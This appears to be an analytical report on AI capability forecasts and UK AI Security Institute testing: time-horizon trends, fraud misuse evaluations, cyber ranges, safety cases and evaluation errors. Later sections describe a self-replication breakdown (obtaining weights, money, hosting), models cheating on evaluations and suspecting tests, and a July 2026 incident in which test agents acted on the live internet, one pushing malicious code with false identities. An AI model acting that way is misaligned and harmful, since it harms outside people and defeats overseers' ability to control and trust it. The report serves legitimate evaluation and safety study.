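Hobbs and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months for software. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months. Over two years, starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, the difference is large:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth | 50% horizon after two years |
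|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 times | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | 102 times | 232 hours |

The second result is nearly six 40-hour working weeks. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so a modest error in the rate causes a very large error in the forecast.

Each OECD scenario changes the formula. In *Progress Stalls*, the horizon doubles once more, to 274 minutes, and then stops growing. In *Progress Slows*, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the horizon doubles only four or five times before mid-2030 and reaches about two days. In *Progress Continues*, the horizon doubles eight times in the 56 months after October 2025, reaching 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or 24 days.

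Those are 24-hour days. A person working 40 hours a week would need almost 15 weeks to work 35,072 minutes, so the summary's description of tasks that take "a month" understates the paper's projection for software.

In *Progress Accelerates*, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes seven months, the next takes 6.3 and the one after that 5.7. However many doublings there are, they take no more than 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months in total, so the formula produces an infinitely long task in 2031, which no real trend can do. The team stops its projections at one-month tasks because it expects the measure to break down there. It also calls the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". With 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, with 3% in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037.

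The paper's chart of the four paths uses 80% horizons, but its scenario descriptions use 50% horizons. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that an 80% horizon is five to ten times shorter than a 50% horizon. At the seven-month doubling time, that gap is equivalent to 16 to 23 months of progress, so readers who compare the chart directly with the text could mistake it for a difference in AI progress.

### The record to December 2026

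The seven-month doubling time, an average over models released since 2019, was already out of date when the paper appeared. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates to about 196 days for the whole period, but only about 131 days, or a little over four months, for the years since 2023.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On the paper's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. For that month, fifteen months after GPT-5, the OECD's formula gives about 10 hours under *Progress Continues* and about 11 under *Progress Accelerates*. Software capability has therefore grown faster than in any of the four projections, including the one the OECD team designed to represent dramatic progress.

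The size of the lead is uncertain because the 137 minutes and the 27 hours come from different sets of tasks. METR wrote new tasks because estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an example, METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A line from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would suggest a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's estimate of the doubling time. With such a wide interval, that line is very weak evidence, and a trend that METR measures within one set of tasks is much better.

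Two reanalyses give more support to the trend than to the individual readings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so a model's horizon can grow very easily within that range. GPT-5 was already past that range, so this cannot explain the fast growth since August 2025.

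The 80% horizon is more useful for work that has to be right most of the time. If the OECD's ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly three to five hours, but this figure is calculated from an old ratio rather than measured.

Ordinary work is also harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace, but one this large is a reason not to convert horizons directly into predictions about jobs.

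The November tests also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The OECD's interviewees had correctly expected slower progress where success is hard to verify, although the projections underestimated progress in software.

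A METR study at Anthropic in October 2026 provides new evidence for the mechanism behind *Progress Accelerates*, in which AI helps to develop its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main result. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Still, policymakers can no longer treat this scenario as a remote possibility.

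### Whether progress can still stall

*Progress Stalls*, as the OECD team defined it, is no longer plausible for software. The scenario capped the 50% horizon at 274 minutes, or about 4.6 hours. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its list on 19 December 2025, and Cotra gives that model a horizon of about five hours. The best estimate was therefore above the cap six weeks before the OECD published the paper. Two and a half weeks after publication, even the lower bound of Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval was above the cap.

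The scenario would still fail if the human completion times were wrong. If METR's tasks take people half as long as it estimates, GPT-5's horizon was also half as long, and the ceiling would be lower too.

Progress could still stall in other fields, as the scenario describes. The OECD's figures show a doubling time of 20 months for self-driving cars, and METR's software tests provide no evidence about robots or conversations between several people.

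Progress could also stop now. Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then reaches a plateau. The 2026 record doesn't rule this out, because a limit on electricity or a collapse in investment could still end a rapid trend. But a plateau that began today would leave the world with much better AI than the plateau in the paper would. A 27-hour horizon is already more than half of the two days that *Progress Slows* projects for 2030. At either doubling time, software horizons would pass two days in the first half of 2027.

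A government that wants a cautious scenario should therefore assume that AI stays as it is in December 2026, while companies and criminals spend four years learning to use it.

### The scenarios in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* brought the four paths to a wider audience. The OECD describes its paper as a source of "empirical foresight" for the report's safety assessment. The report's four possibilities for 2030 match the OECD's, except that the one in which progress stalls leaves AI near its early 2026 level instead of its 2025 level. The paper therefore helped establish the range of futures governments should prepare for. Governments could not use it to decide which safeguards to require, because it describes capabilities and contains no risk scenarios.

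The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it seems. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Safety Report, was one of the OECD's nine interviewees, and the OECD team thanks several of the report's writers for their input. The British scenarios are also connected to the OECD's work, because the AI Security Institute helped to revise them and one of its staff was another OECD interviewee. Similar paths in all three documents therefore don't amount to three independent opinions.

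### How often scenarios need revision

Almost four months passed between the OECD's last evidence and publication. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading 50% horizon doubles in that time, so the starting point is too low by a factor of two on the day of release.

An institute could set its revision date by deciding how much error it will accept. Suppose it can tolerate a starting point that is wrong by a factor of four, which is two doublings. It would have to revise after 14 months if horizons double every seven months, but after about seven months if they double every 3.6 months.

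Public bodies don't need to interview experts and rewrite their scenario narratives twice a year, and few could. The OECD's projections consist of a starting value, a doubling time and a rule for each path, so one analyst could update them in an afternoon whenever METR publishes new measurements. The narratives and capability scores could wait for an annual review, unless a public model passes the level that a scenario gives for 2030. Under that exception, the OECD would have withdrawn the software part of *Progress Stalls* before publication, because a public model had already passed its 2030 level.

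## How the UK AI Security Institute turns risk scenarios into tests

The OECD's four paths are estimates of how capable AI may become by 2030, but governments also need to know what people could do with that capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts by describing how AI could contribute to a serious crime or accident. It then works out which capabilities a model would need and tests whether the model has them. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, sets out this method for cyberattacks, crime and autonomous AI systems.

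### From a harm to a measurement

AISI draws up its cyber risk scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, and its crime scenarios with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security agencies. It then lists the capabilities a model would need in each scenario and asks how much skill a person would need to get the model to use them.

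Some of those capabilities matter much more than others. A gang that wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom might already write convincing emails but have no member who can find their way around a large computer network. A model that could handle networks would remove the gang's main obstacle, or bottleneck, while one that wrote better emails would hardly help. In 2025 the search for bottlenecks was still partly a plan. The agenda lists it among the future goals for cyber research, and has a similar goal of splitting crime risk models into "load bearing activities".

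By May 2025, AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests, the hardest of which require roughly expert-level skill. Staff can run them quickly before a release, but the tests often underestimate what a model can do, because a skilled attacker would notice its mistakes and step in. AISI therefore also has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly, and estimates the least human help the model needs to finish a task.

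Relating the scores to real-world risk is the hardest step, because a capability is only one input to a risk model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, add that test results only partly predict how often an attack will happen. The model's score would not show whether the gang finds the model too slow or unreliable to use, or whether a hospital has backups good enough to keep its losses small if the attack works.

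AISI planned to close part of this gap with experiments on people. Novices would attempt cyber tasks with either an AI model or only the internet, and the difference between the groups would directly measure uplift. AISI and its American counterpart also lack common standards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic object to this, and that some critics think tests like AISI's cannot establish whether a model is safe. Common tests would make results easier to compare, but would still leave out most of what determines frequency and damage.

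### Fault trees, STPA and sub-capabilities

Police can tell AISI how frauds usually work, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that act on their own and get out of control. AISI maps these risks with fault trees and STPA, which it adapts from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A simplified, invented example shows what each method can contribute.

A fault tree might have "a model runs on computers that its developer cannot switch off" at the top. Three causes joined by AND would sit below it: the model has obtained a copy of its weights (the numbers that make it up), it has found a computer to run them on, and nobody has shut the copy down. All three must happen, so a model that cannot obtain its weights, or cannot find a computer to run them on, cannot cause the accident alone.

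An STPA analyst would instead diagram the people and programs that are supposed to control the model. An engineer can halt the model, for instance, but she relies on activity logs that reach her an hour late. Her order may come too late even if every part of the system works as designed. The analyst would then ask whether the model could finish the job within an hour, a question that did not come up in the fault tree.

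AISI compares these maps with the protections that developers use or expect to use, and looks for capabilities that would defeat them. Such capabilities are usually too broad to test directly, so AISI splits them into sub-capabilities and arranges these in a *directed acyclic graph*. This is a diagram of items joined by arrows, in which nobody can follow the arrows back to where they started. A very small one for self-replication might look like this:

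- "Copy itself across the internet" requires "get a copy of its weights", "get a computer" and "keep the copy running".
- "Get a computer" requires "get money" and "open an account with a hosting company".
- "Keep the copy running" requires "get money", this time for the monthly bill, and "repair software faults".

"Get money" appears twice, which is why AISI needs a graph instead of a simple tree. Suppose a model can get its weights with a probability of 90%, get money with 20%, open an account with 80% and repair faults with 90%, and that these are independent. The chance that it can do everything is:

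0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 13%

An analyst who drew a tree and counted money twice would get a total of less than 3%. The example also shows why bottlenecks deserve most of the attention. If the model were certain to get its weights, the total would rise only from 13% to 14%, but if its chance of getting money rose to 60%, the total would be 39%.

AISI built 50 tasks to cover its own, much larger breakdown of self-replication. It believes that no other benchmark covers this risk model as fully. The tasks can show progress on the individual parts long before any model can replicate itself from start to finish. But a model that passes every part may still fail to combine them, and it may also find a route that is not in the graph. AISI's later cyber tests address both problems.

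### The fraud and cybercrime framework

AISI's early crime tests were crude. Staff asked a model single questions, some openly criminal and some ambiguous, and another model classified each answer as a refusal, insubstantial or substantial. These tests could miss risks because real fraud takes many steps, and a model that refuses one blunt request may still help with a series of milder ones. Incident reports could not make up for this weakness. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that criminals conceal fraud and that reports do not always name the model used.

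*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. The AISI team worked with law enforcement and policy experts to choose three common and costly crimes. In a romance scam, a criminal builds a false relationship online and asks for money. In CEO impersonation, a criminal poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer funds or share sensitive information. In identity theft, a criminal acquires someone's personal data and uses it in their name.

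The team then derived the test questions from a risk model. Using Britain's Fraud Act 2006 and records of past incidents, it divided fraud into six stages:

1. planning
2. gathering information about targets
3. falsifying identities or documents
4. contacting and deceiving victims
5. avoiding detection
6. reaching more victims

Mai and colleagues started from the statute because it defines fraud by what offenders do and intend, regardless of which methods are common, so the stages should go out of date slowly.

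Each crime has three threat profiles: a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. Three crimes and three profiles make nine variants. For each variant, the team wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each of the six stages. Each question had two versions, one stating a criminal purpose and one giving an innocent reason, which makes 9 × 12 × 2 = 216 questions. The team tested fourteen models in different configurations across 1,674 of these twelve-question conversations, for a total of 20,088 evaluations, and ran each one five times.

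The experts helped write two scales from 1 to 6. *Actionability* measures whether an answer contains material that a criminal could use immediately. *Information access* measures whether the answer goes beyond what the experts thought a web search would find. The table groups the levels and gives the share of answers in each group, with the middle row calculated from the other two.

| Score | Actionability | Share | Information access | Share |
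|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or basic search results | 67.5% |
| 3 | Tailored draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than a person's own research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready-to-use material, or tools that carry out tasks | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or insights that are hard to find | 7.5% |

The model GPT-4.1 did the grading. On actionability, its agreement with human experts was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 between the experts themselves. On information access, its agreement with the experts was 0.79, about the same as the 0.76 between them. The paper's list of limitations contradicts these figures by describing the model's agreement with experts as weaker on information access than on actionability.

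Mai and colleagues conclude that the models offered relatively little uplift unless someone made extensive efforts to get round their safeguards. The actionability scores support this conclusion better than the information scores. Almost a third of all answers went beyond the web-search baseline, but the experts had estimated that baseline, because nobody carried out the searches. The study also had no group of people who attempted the same tasks unaided, so it cannot measure uplift in the strict sense.

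The overall percentages also depend on the mix of questions and models. Half of the questions stated a criminal purpose, which a careful criminal would hide. Giving an innocent reason instead raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The choice of model affected actionability even more. With innocent-sounding questions, the predicted score ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B retrained to remove its safety training. For actionability, 22.5% of answers from the two models without safety training scored 4 or more, four times the overall rate.

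A small model scored as the most useful to criminals because the framework measures willingness as well as ability. A highly capable model that refuses gets a 1, and so does a model that cannot help. This scoring suits a developer who wants to check its safety training. For the Home Office, the more important figure is the score of the most helpful model that a criminal can download, which an average over fourteen models does not show.

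The threat profiles barely changed the answers, but they can still matter to the risk because an organised group could do more with the same answer than a beginner could. Simple jailbreaks, instructions meant to override a model's safeguards, had no measurable effect, but the team did not try sophisticated ones. Among six models that can reason at length before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more help.

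The study covered only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. The newest models it tested date from 2025. AISI can put the same questions to newer models and compare the scores, which is the main benefit of a fixed set. But the questions will also need revision as criminals change their methods.

### Simulated company networks

AISI began its cyber tests with questions in a chat window and moved on to "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. It grades its narrow cyber tasks from "technical non-expert", roughly the level of a data analyst with little knowledge of security, up to "expert". No model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but by April 2026 the best model succeeded at 73% of them.

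A puzzle tests one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also describes puzzles as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore built *cyber ranges* to meet the needs of risk modelling. These are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long sequence of steps. In early 2026, AISI tested seven models on its first two ranges.

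The first, "The Last Ones", represents a small company with weak defences. An attack on it involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The second, "Cooling Tower", also includes technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success on The Last Ones, in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model. The table also includes Zero Energy, a much harder network that AISI reported on in December.

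| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
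| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower is more convincing. AISI warns that its estimates can change with a later version of a model, even when the developer has not released a new model. A rule that requires testing only when a new model comes out would miss such changes.

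AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon like METR's, measured on narrow cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and the two models it reported on that spring were well above this faster trend.

The tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the models' abilities. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, although it allows up to 100 million on the ranges. The lower limit makes the results understate what the models can do, but without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

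### The Zero Energy test

AISI responded with harder networks. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

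Both of OpenAI's Astra models took control of the network's research section without human help in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours at $429. The fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

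Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it a different kind of test. In a conventional risk scenario, analysts describe a route to harm and check whether a model can follow it, so they learn nothing about routes they have not imagined. On Zero Energy, the models found their own routes. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Analysts can study these routes afterwards and add them to the risk model.

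The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same performance.
- Software watched the computers for malicious activity, but no person or AI system responded to an attack.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so they could skip the company's outer defences.
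- One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The network also had no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual today, according to Zorz. The test shows that, from a favourable starting position, these models can take over a small, well-secured network that nobody is watching. It is much weaker evidence that they could do so against a company with a security team on duty, or when starting from outside the network.

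Switching off the safeguards was sensible because AISI wanted to know what the models could do, while the fraud team had asked what they would do for a user who made little effort. Knowing what models can do also matters for those that have no effective safeguards. In 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best private models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag holds for whole networks, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

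OpenAI had already judged that both models met its own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its findings consistent with that view. The test had no legal effect because Britain has no threshold of its own for AISI to apply, but it led the NCSC to call on organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

AISI now has trouble producing hard enough tests as fast as models improve. It spent five months on a network that two models solved the first time it tested them. In February, it had estimated that cyber horizons double in less time than that. A test that the best models always pass can no longer show the limits of their ability, though it can still rank them by time and cost. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as its predecessor.

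### Safety cases and what a failed test can prove

AISI promotes *safety cases*, which make test results useful for decisions by stating what the results are evidence for. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular use. It contains a main claim, the arguments that support it and the evidence behind each argument. The main claim might be that a developer can offer a model to the public without making serious cyberattacks more likely.

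In November 2024 AISI published a template for an *inability argument*, the part of a safety case that shows a model lacks a dangerous capability. For failed tests to establish this, the risk scenarios must cover the realistic ways the model could cause harm, the tests must be no harder than the real tasks, so that a model that fails them would fail in reality too, and the testers must have elicited the model's best performance.

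Many of the caveats about cyber ranges weaken the evidence from a model's success but strengthen the evidence from its failure. For example, a network without defenders is easier to attack than a real one. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, even with extra starting access and no defenders, which is better evidence of a limit than the same failure on a closely guarded network would have been.

It is still not proof, partly because testers make few attempts. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

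1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Attackers can also try more often than testers do. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a test, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty runs. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy was $168 a run, so fifty attempts at that price would cost $8,400.

A model may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. When Mythos Preview first failed on Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI therefore cautioned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An official who read only the score might have concluded that power stations and factories were safe from it. A month later, a newer version completed the whole range. Models can also hide their ability, and token limits can keep them from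 showing it.

A success is easier to interpret, because one genuine success shows that a model can do something under the test's conditions. Testers must check that it is genuine, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. Even a genuine success on a range doesn't show whether anyone will use the model for a real attack, or how much damage would follow.

After Zero Energy, OpenAI can hardly argue that its Astra models are unable to attack a well-secured network. A safety case for these models must instead rely on safeguards, with evidence that determined users cannot get round those safeguards. AISI published an example of such a case in May 2025. The evidence is hard to produce because an automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026 defeats the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

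Developers of open-weight models have fewer options, since users can remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training could undo the effect.

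## How institutes correct their testing procedures

A model's score in a cyber test depends partly on decisions staff make before the test begins, such as how many tokens the model may use and whether it can reach the internet. Institutes have only a few years' experience making these decisions, and some have turned out to be wrong. Institutes usually discover these mistakes by comparing methods or rereading their own records, but in July 2026 AISI discovered one because a security alarm went off.

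### Joint tests of AI agents

Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

The network's third joint test, in July 2025, covered AI agents and was its largest until then. Staff from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that they were studying the test method more than the models, which are identified in the results only by letter.

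Singapore led the half of the exercise that tested whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Two models acted as agents in nine languages, on about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 software tools. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked the verdicts in their own languages. One judge disagreed with the people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the judges were too lenient. These are large errors for a safety score. An agent that people passed 37% of the time would score 60% if a judge wrongly passed it in another 23% of cases and made no other errors.

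Even so, the agents passed only about 40% of the time in English, and the better model's best result in any language was about 57%. An earlier exercise on conversation had produced pass rates of up to 99%, although with different models and topics. The institutes also found that they needed to record an agent's reasoning, because an agent can plan something unsafe and then fail to carry it out. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes a follow-up exercise with more realistic tasks, designed after the joint test showed that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them.

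The UK led the other half, in which institutes ran two open models on public sets of cyber tasks. The institutes all started from identical settings, then each changed some.

| What the institutes examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Model F became less accurate as it rose, while Model E hardly changed |
| Number of attempts | The two models responded differently |
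| Token limit, doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Instructions and tools | Small changes had no significant effect |
| Faults in the test computers | The models met them in 13–40% of the tasks they failed |

No one had chosen the condition in the last row. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks and meets a fault in 40% of its failures (20 tasks), its score on working computers could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The top of that range is unlikely because the tasks were still solvable in other ways, but an official who saw only the 50% would not know there was a range. The institutes concluded that testers should try settings on a few tasks for each model and confirm that every task is solvable. They could not conclude much more because they had tested only two models and few variations.

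### What the network agreed and left open

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement from the meeting. Most are ordinary scientific practice, such as deciding what a test is for before running it, reporting enough for others to repeat it, and stating how uncertain the result is. The members also agreed that tests should cover different languages and cultures, which the Singapore exercise had shown to be difficult.

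The institutes agreed on method but did not all share the same purposes. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The members left five questions open. One was whether a test should be based on a risk model at all, as AISI's work is. Supporters argued that a risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario. Others pointed out that some tests, such as public benchmarks, only measure performance. The other questions were what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it.

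UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that several members later published. France's institute advised evaluators to ask first which results would change a decision. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker. These answers are sensible, but they come from individual institutes and are not binding.

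The network finished its first common guidance when it met in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers. Evaluators often adjust their instructions to get the best performance from a model, and if they report the score on the same tasks they used for the adjustments, the score will be too high. The network therefore advises them to divide the tasks into separate sets, with a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score.

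The rule makes the final score less precise. If 25 tasks out of 100 produce the score, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 points for all 100. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because a larger set of tasks would need a smaller share for adjustments.

The guidance only partly addresses risk models. It recommends threat models as one source of evidence when a benchmark relates to the evaluators' concern but does not measure it directly. It excludes uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results. It also excludes agents, a year after the joint exercise on them, and the network plans to deal with these next.

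### Computing caps and cheating

In the same month, UK AISI reported two faults in its field's measurements that push scores in opposite directions. The first was the cap on computing. Raising it changed how capable the agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the best models seemed to improve.

In the joint exercise a year earlier, by contrast, doubling the limit to 5 million tokens had hardly helped. One of the two models tended to stop early, and the other continued but made little use of the extra tokens. The institutes had warned at the time that more capable models might benefit more from a higher limit. AISI nevertheless kept the lower limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrow cyber tasks.

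A cap can distort a trend as well as a score. In an invented example, last year's best model could do one-hour tasks with or without the cap, while this year's can do four-hour tasks with the cap and 16-hour tasks without it. Testing with the cap would therefore show fourfold growth in task length instead of 16-fold.

| | Last year | This year | Doubling time | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
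| With the cap | 1 hour | 4 hours | 6 months | 16 hours |
| Without the cap | 1 hour | 16 hours | 3 months | 256 hours |

A government that relied on the capped results would plan for much slower AI progress. It could not remove the cap altogether, because long attempts cost money, but it could ask for results at several caps and check whether performance was still rising at the highest one.

The second fault was that models sometimes cheated, getting credit without solving the task as intended. NAAIMES gives examples such as looking up a benchmark's answers online or finding a solution left in the test environment. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, but this does not show how many individual attempts involved it.

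Correcting a score for cheating is harder than detecting the cheating. Suppose a model gets credit for 60 tasks out of 100, and reviewers find that it cheated on 12 of those. If they count the 12 as failures, the score is 48%. If they discard them, it is 48 out of 88, or 55%. Neither is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the 12 without cheating if no shortcut had been available. Reviewers would do best to report the range from 48% to 60% and explain why.

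Cheating inflates scores and caps lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to roughly cancel. They affect different tasks and different models, and a persistent model may benefit from a higher cap partly because it has more time to find a shortcut.

The network's remedies for cheating include using software to search transcripts for signs of it and checking a sample of the results against human judgement. This check matters because the automated judges in the joint exercise missed inconsistencies that people noticed. The network also recommended switching off internet access wherever a test did not need it, to protect the accuracy of scores, and within days AISI had a more urgent reason to do so.

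### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. Such suspicion affects evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of ability. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test shows less about how it would behave unobserved, whereas completing a hard cyber task shows that the model can do it, whatever it believed about being tested.

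Evaluators cannot solve the problem by discarding the affected runs, because at that rate only 20 of 500 runs would be left. Those 20 could also be affected, since NAAIMES cautions that a model may suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning, and nobody has a settled way to measure that.

More realistic tests should help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

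An agent that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. If it decides that everything around it is part of the test, it may see no reason to avoid harming the people it encounters. This became a practical concern in July 2026, in a case involving real people.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, and gave each agent a task such as finding a protected piece of data. As usual in its cyber tests, it allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse.

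Between 25 and 28 July, some agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet against people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, most in a single sustained effort by one agent. That agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

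| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 crossed the line in 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left material in public that later agents found and used. Fewer runs might have been affected if AISI had run each test separately. None of the other five models crossed the line, but this is weak evidence that they wouldn't, since they averaged fewer than nine runs each.

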